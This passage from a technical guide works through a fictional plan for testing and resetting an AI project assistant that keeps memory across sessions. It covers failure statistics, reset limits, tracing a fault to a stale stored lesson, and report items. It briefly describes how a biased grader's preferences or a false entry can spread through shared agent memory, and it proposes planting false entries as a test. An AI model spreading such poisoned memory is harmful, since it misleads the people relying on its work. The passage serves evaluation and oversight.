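Some sudden changes come from the operator, who knows about them in advance. If a new model takes over writing the memory at session 30 and damages it, as in some of the replacement experiments described earlier, an agent with resets due every 50 sessions will work with the damaged memory for up to 20 sessions. Clearing that memory will not restore the lost facts, so the operator should save the memory just before such a change, even if no reset is due. *ChronoMem* (2026), a memory system designed for this kind of recovery,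 keeps dated snapshots of an agent's memory. The user can restore one by giving its version number or describing the earlier state in ordinary language.

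## A worked test and reset plan for one agent

A building firm wants an AI assistant to help manage one project for six months. The firm and its test results are fictional, but the calculations use the methods described earlier. The assistant drafts emails, orders materials and writes a weekly status document. Between sessions it keeps the project's files, short lessons about how to do its work, and notes on facts such as prices and contractors. The firm expects about 50 sessions a month, or 300 in total.

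### Serious failures and sessions

Before the first test, the operator lists the actions that count as serious failures. For this assistant, they are sending project information to someone outside the project, committing money based on an outdated figure, deleting a file without permission, and carrying out a request it should have refused. A program can detect the first three from a simulated email account, ordering system and file store. If the assistant gives a wrong date and the user corrects it, the tester records a minor error and the run continues.

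The operator counts the assistant's age in sessions, not tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) points out that a session can contain several complete attempts at a task or none, and that one attempt can span several sessions. An order that takes three sessions to arrange therefore adds three to the assistant's age, because the harness updates the memory after each session.

### Aged and fresh copies

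The tester first runs a pilot with 60 copies of the agent, each serving a different simulated project for up to 100 sessions. Six copies have a serious failure by session 50, and 21 by session 100.

Before the pilot starts, the tester randomly picks ten of the copies to compare with fresh ones. These ten keep running even after a failure, because comparing only the survivors would make aging look milder. At session 50, each aged copy gets 40 ordinary tasks, and a fresh copy gets the same tasks along with the facts it needs. In 44 of the 400 pairs of attempts, only the aged copy fails, and in 16, only the fresh copy fails. The aged copies' success rate is therefore 7 percentage points lower than the fresh copies'. The margin of error is about 4 points, or somewhat more because the 40 tasks given to one aged copy share a history.

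### A 21-session limit

The pilot's serious failures fit roughly the same Weibull curve as the earlier scheduling example, with a shape k of about 2 and a scale of about 150 sessions. The firm will accept at most a 2% chance of a serious failure between resets, so the longest interval between resets is again 21 sessions, or about 13 days of use.

With only 21 failures, k could plausibly be from about 1.3 to 3. If k is 1.3, a curve that matches the failures by session 100 gives a 5.5% chance of failing by session 21. The limit is therefore provisional until a separate test confirms it.

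The ceiling also applies to each cycle rather than to the whole project. With 14 resets in six months, the chance of at least one serious failure is about 24%, compared with 98% without resets. To keep that chance at 2% for the whole project, the operator would have to reset the assistant after every session, which would leave it with almost no memory. The firm therefore also requires a person to approve any email to an outside address, a safeguard that works however long the assistant has run since its last reset.

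### 114 short runs or eight long ones

By the run-count formula, the operator can show 98% reliability with 90% confidence by completing 114 runs of 21 sessions without a failure, or eight runs of 84 sessions if k is 2. The short runs take 2,394 sessions in total and the long ones take 672. But the pilot results don't rule out a k of 1.3, which would reduce the confidence from the eight long runs to 62%, so the operator chooses the 114 short runs. The pilot runs don't count toward the total because the operator used them to choose the limit.

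Running 2,394 sessions would cost less than $50 at the prices Zhu and colleagues paid to run AgingBench with gpt-6-luna. Testing an assistant that uses tools and talks to a simulated user would cost more, but probably not enough to justify relying on an uncertain k.

If the fitted curve is right, the assistant has a 1.9% chance of failing in each run and would pass this test only about 11% of the time. The operator would have to shorten the limit to about 11 sessions, or make the assistant more reliable, to give it a roughly even chance of passing.

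### Checkpoints within each run

The tester places checkpoints after sessions 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 21. They are closest together at the start because the agents Zhao and colleagues studied changed most in their early sessions. In AgingBench, some memory systems had already lost facts by the first checkpoint, at session 8.

Each copy answers 20 of the 200 probes, the same 20 at every checkpoint. The 114 copies therefore give 2,280 answers per checkpoint, compared with 22,800 if every copy answered all 200. If accuracy is about 90%, its standard error is about 0.6 points, and a control chart would usually flag a lasting drop of 2 points within three checkpoints.

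The firm's tester sends the probes to saved copies. This matters even for simple questions, because MemoryOS, one of the systems in AgingBench, changes its stored state when it searches. Like Zhu and colleagues, the tester also archives the memory at every checkpoint and saves the result of every model call, so that a run can be replayed exactly.

### Tracing two failures

Two of the 114 runs fail, one at session 16 and the other at session 19. In both, the assistant emails a price list to a contractor who has left the project. The tester loads the state saved at session 15 into new copies of the assistant and repeats the sessions that followed, and the mistake usually happens again.

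The tester first restarts the programs in case one of them is aging, but this makes no difference. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) found that rising memory use was the most consistent sign of aging, and that some programs written by people aged as much as those written by models.

The diagnostic ladder reveals no fault either, because the assistant correctly answers "Which contractors are still on the project?" But the mistake disappears when the tester replaces the aged memory with a fresh one. The tester then repeatedly removes half of the notes and lessons and traces the mistake to a lesson from session 5: "Copy all contractors on price updates to avoid follow-up questions." This was sensible advice until one of the contractors left the project.

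### Removing a lesson and its effects

Deleting that lesson may not be enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error can return after someone deletes the lesson that caused it. The agent's past records still show it following the deleted lesson, so it may write that lesson again when it draws new ones from those records. Other lessons based on the original also stay in memory. Here, the records still contain a dozen emails copied to every contractor.

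Wang and colleagues suggest keeping raw records of past tasks but no lessons. For each new task, the agent either reads relevant records directly or writes temporary guidance from them, which the harness then discards. They compared this with storing the guidance for later use, over ten rounds of updates:

| Model and test | Success with guidance stored | Success with guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
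| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the guidance helped in all four comparisons, but much more with the weaker model. In five of six settings, a system that scores and prunes its lessons did no better than one that simply stores them, though the two systems also differed in other ways. The experiments do not show how often a deleted error comes back.

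The operator adopts this design, so the agent keeps each lesson only for the task it was written for. Every 21 sessions, the harness also rebuilds the factual notes from all the original logs at once. It keeps a separate record of facts the user has confirmed, such as contract prices, and does not change the project files. The old emails stay in the logs, with a label to show that the contractor has since left.

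After any deletion, the tester has to repeat all the probes, because removing a note can help with one task and hurt another. When Cloos and colleagues removed a throwing technique from one agent's notes, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a block onto a peak. But it got more objects onto the peak in another task, probably because it went back to placing them by hand.

Repairing an assistant already in use would take more work. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) describes how deleted information survives in summaries, plans and cached data, and proposes replaying the agent's work from the first step that used the information. If that was step 400 of 1,000, the system must replay 601 steps. In the paper's checks, replay worked as well as a full reset with a fraction of the work, but it cannot undo an email the agent has already sent or predict what a user would have said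 instead.

More selective repairs require less computation but leave more of the problem uncorrected. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), replaying only the affected steps took an average of 5.7 model calls, compared with 24 for a broader replay, but the measured recurrence of the fault was 0.27 rather than 0.07.

The revised assistant then completes 114 new runs without a serious failure. The estimate of k from the pilot may no longer apply to it, but full-length runs do not depend on k. The operator reports both attempts, because a second try makes it easier to pass by luck.

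### What survives 14 resets

Those runs all began with a new assistant and ended at the first reset. The reset keeps the files and confirmed facts, so it does not return the assistant to its original state. The tester therefore runs 20 copies for the full 300 sessions, resetting each one every 21 sessions. At each checkpoint, a control copy with correct notes and clean files answers the same probes.

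| Cycle | Sessions | Score at start | Score at end | Control copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–21 | 95% | 91% | 95% |
| 5 | 85–105 | 92% | 88% | 95% |
| 10 | 190–210 | 88% | 84% | 94% |
| 14 | 274–294 | 85% | 81% | 95% |

Each reset recovers about three of the four points lost since the previous one. The rest of the loss accumulates, so the assistant starts its fourteenth cycle with a lower score than it had at the end of its first. The control copy's score stayed steady, so harder probes did not cause the decline.

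Swapping parts between copies shows that the loss comes from the files. Each week, the assistant bases its new status document on the last one, so old prices and names carry over. The operator adds these documents to the reset, so the harness rebuilds them from the logs. In a second set of 20 copies, the starting score stays between 94% and 95%.

Five copies in the first set and three in the second fail seriously. With three failures in 20 copies, the operator can say with 90% confidence that no more than about 30% of such assistants would fail seriously within six months. The 114 shorter runs support a stronger claim, but only for the first 21 sessions.

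A single cycle can also end too early to show a failure. One AgingBench notebook lost 86 notes in a single deletion after session 24, and a reset at session 21 that kept the notebook might not have prevented this.

### If the hazard rate is constant

If the pilot had found 12 failures by session 50 instead of six, and still 21 by session 100, the estimate of k would be close to 1, and the hazard would be about 0.43% per session at every age.

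The operator could still technically meet the 2% ceiling by resetting every four sessions, but the chance of a serious failure in 300 sessions would be 73% with or without those resets.

The operator should then drop the scheduled resets and look for ways to reduce failures at every age, such as requiring more approvals or using a better model. Halving the hazard would lower the six-month risk to 48%. The 7-point gap on ordinary tasks could still justify rebuilding the notes when they become unreliable, but it would not justify scheduled resets to prevent serious failures.

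A constant rate would also change the test, because eight runs of 300 sessions would provide about as much evidence as 114 runs of 21 and would cover the assistant's whole working life. Before relying on a constant rate, the tester should run several copies of each simulated project to check that differences between projects are not masking a rising hazard.

### Agents that share a memory

If the firm later adds more agents that share the assistant's memory, resetting one of them may not be enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent's invented fact can enter a shared workspace, where a second agent treats it as real and others adapt to it. Each agent may reason correctly from the information it has, so none looks faulty. Benchmarks measure how easily agents switch to a wrong answer but not how firmly they hold it afterwards. A tester could measure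 this by planting a false entry, deleting it several sessions later, and recording how long the agents keep acting on it.

*Memory Contagion* (2026) tests whether a biased grader's preferences can reach later agents through stored examples. A preference for answers of a certain length spread with DeepSeek V4-Chat, even when only 20% of the examples were biased. Newer models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, were immune, and a bias toward authority did not spread in any of 15 experiments. Because results differ between models, an operator has to test the one in use.

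Shared memory also needs its own probes. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists four faults to look for: agents seeing entries they should not, outdated entries spreading, contradictions persisting, and entries losing the record of where they came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds errors caused by several agents writing at the same time.

There is little evidence on how long such a test should last. *Emergence World* (2026), which describes a platform for running groups of agents continuously, assumes that drift appears over long periods but does not establish a minimum duration.

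### Proposals for four kinds of agent

An agent working on one long task usually needs a new context rather than a new memory, but how the harness clears the context matters. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), deleting half of the tool output in scattered pieces sent 67 of one coding agent's runs into loops, because the agent sometimes mistook the gaps for damaged code. Only eight runs looped when whole turns were deleted and a notice was left in their place. A second agent solved 31 tasks with immediate deletion of a quarter of its reasoning and tool output, but 69 with delayed deletion.

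The entries in the "Proposal" column below are starting points, not established standards. Operators should replace them with measured values when available.

| Agent | Decision | Proposal | Evidence or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long task | Minimum test | 20 complete runs of the longest task allowed | Zhao's models made more errors on the same steps in longer tasks; the number 20 is an assumption |
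| One long task | Checkpoints | After every stage that a program can check | Assumes the task has such stages |
| One long task | Reset scope | Context only, with a notice in place of old tool output | *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* |
| One long task | Reset trigger | After a verified stage, or when the agent repeats itself | New contexts helped the idle agents of Cloos and colleagues; assumes the saved plan is correct |
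| Memory across sessions | Minimum test | Up to the reset limit after a full reset; the whole working life after partial ones | Tests say nothing about ages they do not reach |
| Memory across sessions | Checkpoints | After sessions 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 21, then every five sessions | Spacing in AgingBench, plus earlier checks for facts lost at the start |
| Memory across sessions | Reset scope | Rebuild notes from the logs and keep confirmed facts | Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiment; assumes the logs are complete |
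| Memory across sessions | Reset trigger | An alarm or the session limit, whichever comes first | The limit assumes a hazard rate that rises with age |
| Learning from experience | Minimum test | 400 tasks, or up to the reset limit if that is shorter | Zhang and colleagues' four agents improved and then declined within 400 steps |
| Learning from experience | Checkpoints | Every 10 tasks up to 100, then every 50 | Zhao and colleagues saw early changes; assumes later ones are slower |
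| Learning from experience | Reset scope | Delete all lessons and keep labeled raw records | Wang and colleagues |
| Learning from experience | Reset trigger | After every task, or after a drop in refusals if the agent stores lessons | Wang and colleagues for the first; the second assumes the probes can detect the drop |
| Shared memory | Minimum test | The whole group together, for as long as its longest-lived member needs | Assumption only |
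| Shared memory | Checkpoints | Every 10 sessions, counted across all agents | Assumes errors spread through writes to the shared memory |
| Shared memory | Reset scope | The false entry and everything derived from it, in every agent | *Forgetting Without Restarting*, which assumes a record of what each agent read |
| Shared memory | Reset trigger | When another agent has read an entry known to be false | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*; assumes early removal limits the spread |

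The checkpoint spacing for learning agents could miss a sudden change, so the tester should also plant a tempting shortcut, like the undeserved refund described above, early in some runs.

### What the evaluation report should state

The operator's report on the building assistant could contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent tested | Exact versions of the model, prompts, tools, memory system and harness |
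| Serious failure | The four actions defined before the pilot |
| Maximum age tested | 21 sessions between resets and 300 in total; up to 100 without a reset in the pilot |
| Number of runs | 60 in the pilot, two sets of 114 short runs and two sets of 20 long runs |
| Serious failures | 21 in the pilot, 2 and 0 in the short runs, 5 and 3 in the long runs |
| Resets | Every 21 sessions, 14 in each long run, with no early resets |
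| Retained state | Logs, confirmed facts and project files other than status documents |
| Cleared or rebuilt state | Guidance after every task; notes and status documents at each reset |
| Version changes | Stored lessons removed after the first short runs; status documents added to the reset after the first long runs |
| Speed | Sessions run back to back with a simulated clock |
| Missing data | Copies stopped by outages, counted up to their last session |

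The report should also give the error rate of the grading. When Zhu and colleagues had a strong model check their questions, it flagged 3.7% as flawed. Their marking rules wrongly rejected 0.26% of answers and wrongly accepted 0.04%. For the building assistant, missed failures matter most. If the program overlooked one serious failure in three, 114 runs without a recorded failure would show about 97% reliability instead of 98%.

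### Mistakes that void the test

The 98% claim would not hold if the tester changed the definition of "serious failure" after seeing the results, stopped copies that seemed about to fail, or let the probes write to the memory under test. An unnoticed model update would also invalidate it, because the runs would no longer test a single agent. If all 114 copies used the same simulated project, the test would provide too little evidence about other projects.

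Some problems only narrow the claim. If an outage had ended every long run at session 200, the operator could still report the results up to that session, but would have to retire the assistant at that point or test further.

Deleting the logs at each reset would preserve the failure count but make the failures much harder to explain. Without the record of session 5, the tester might have concluded that the assistant had forgotten who was on the project. To trace errors, Wang and colleagues label each task record with the identifiers of any stored lessons in the agent's context, and keep those identifiers after the lessons are gone. An identifier shows only that the agent had read a lesson, so the tester still has to rerun the task without that lesson to see whether it caused the error.

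The harness should therefore keep logs and saved states where a reset cannot erase them, at least until the operator finishes investigating. These records contain no real person's data in a test with simulated users, but in live use the firm may have to delete some personal information from them. It should then record what it removed and when, so that investigators know where the gaps are.
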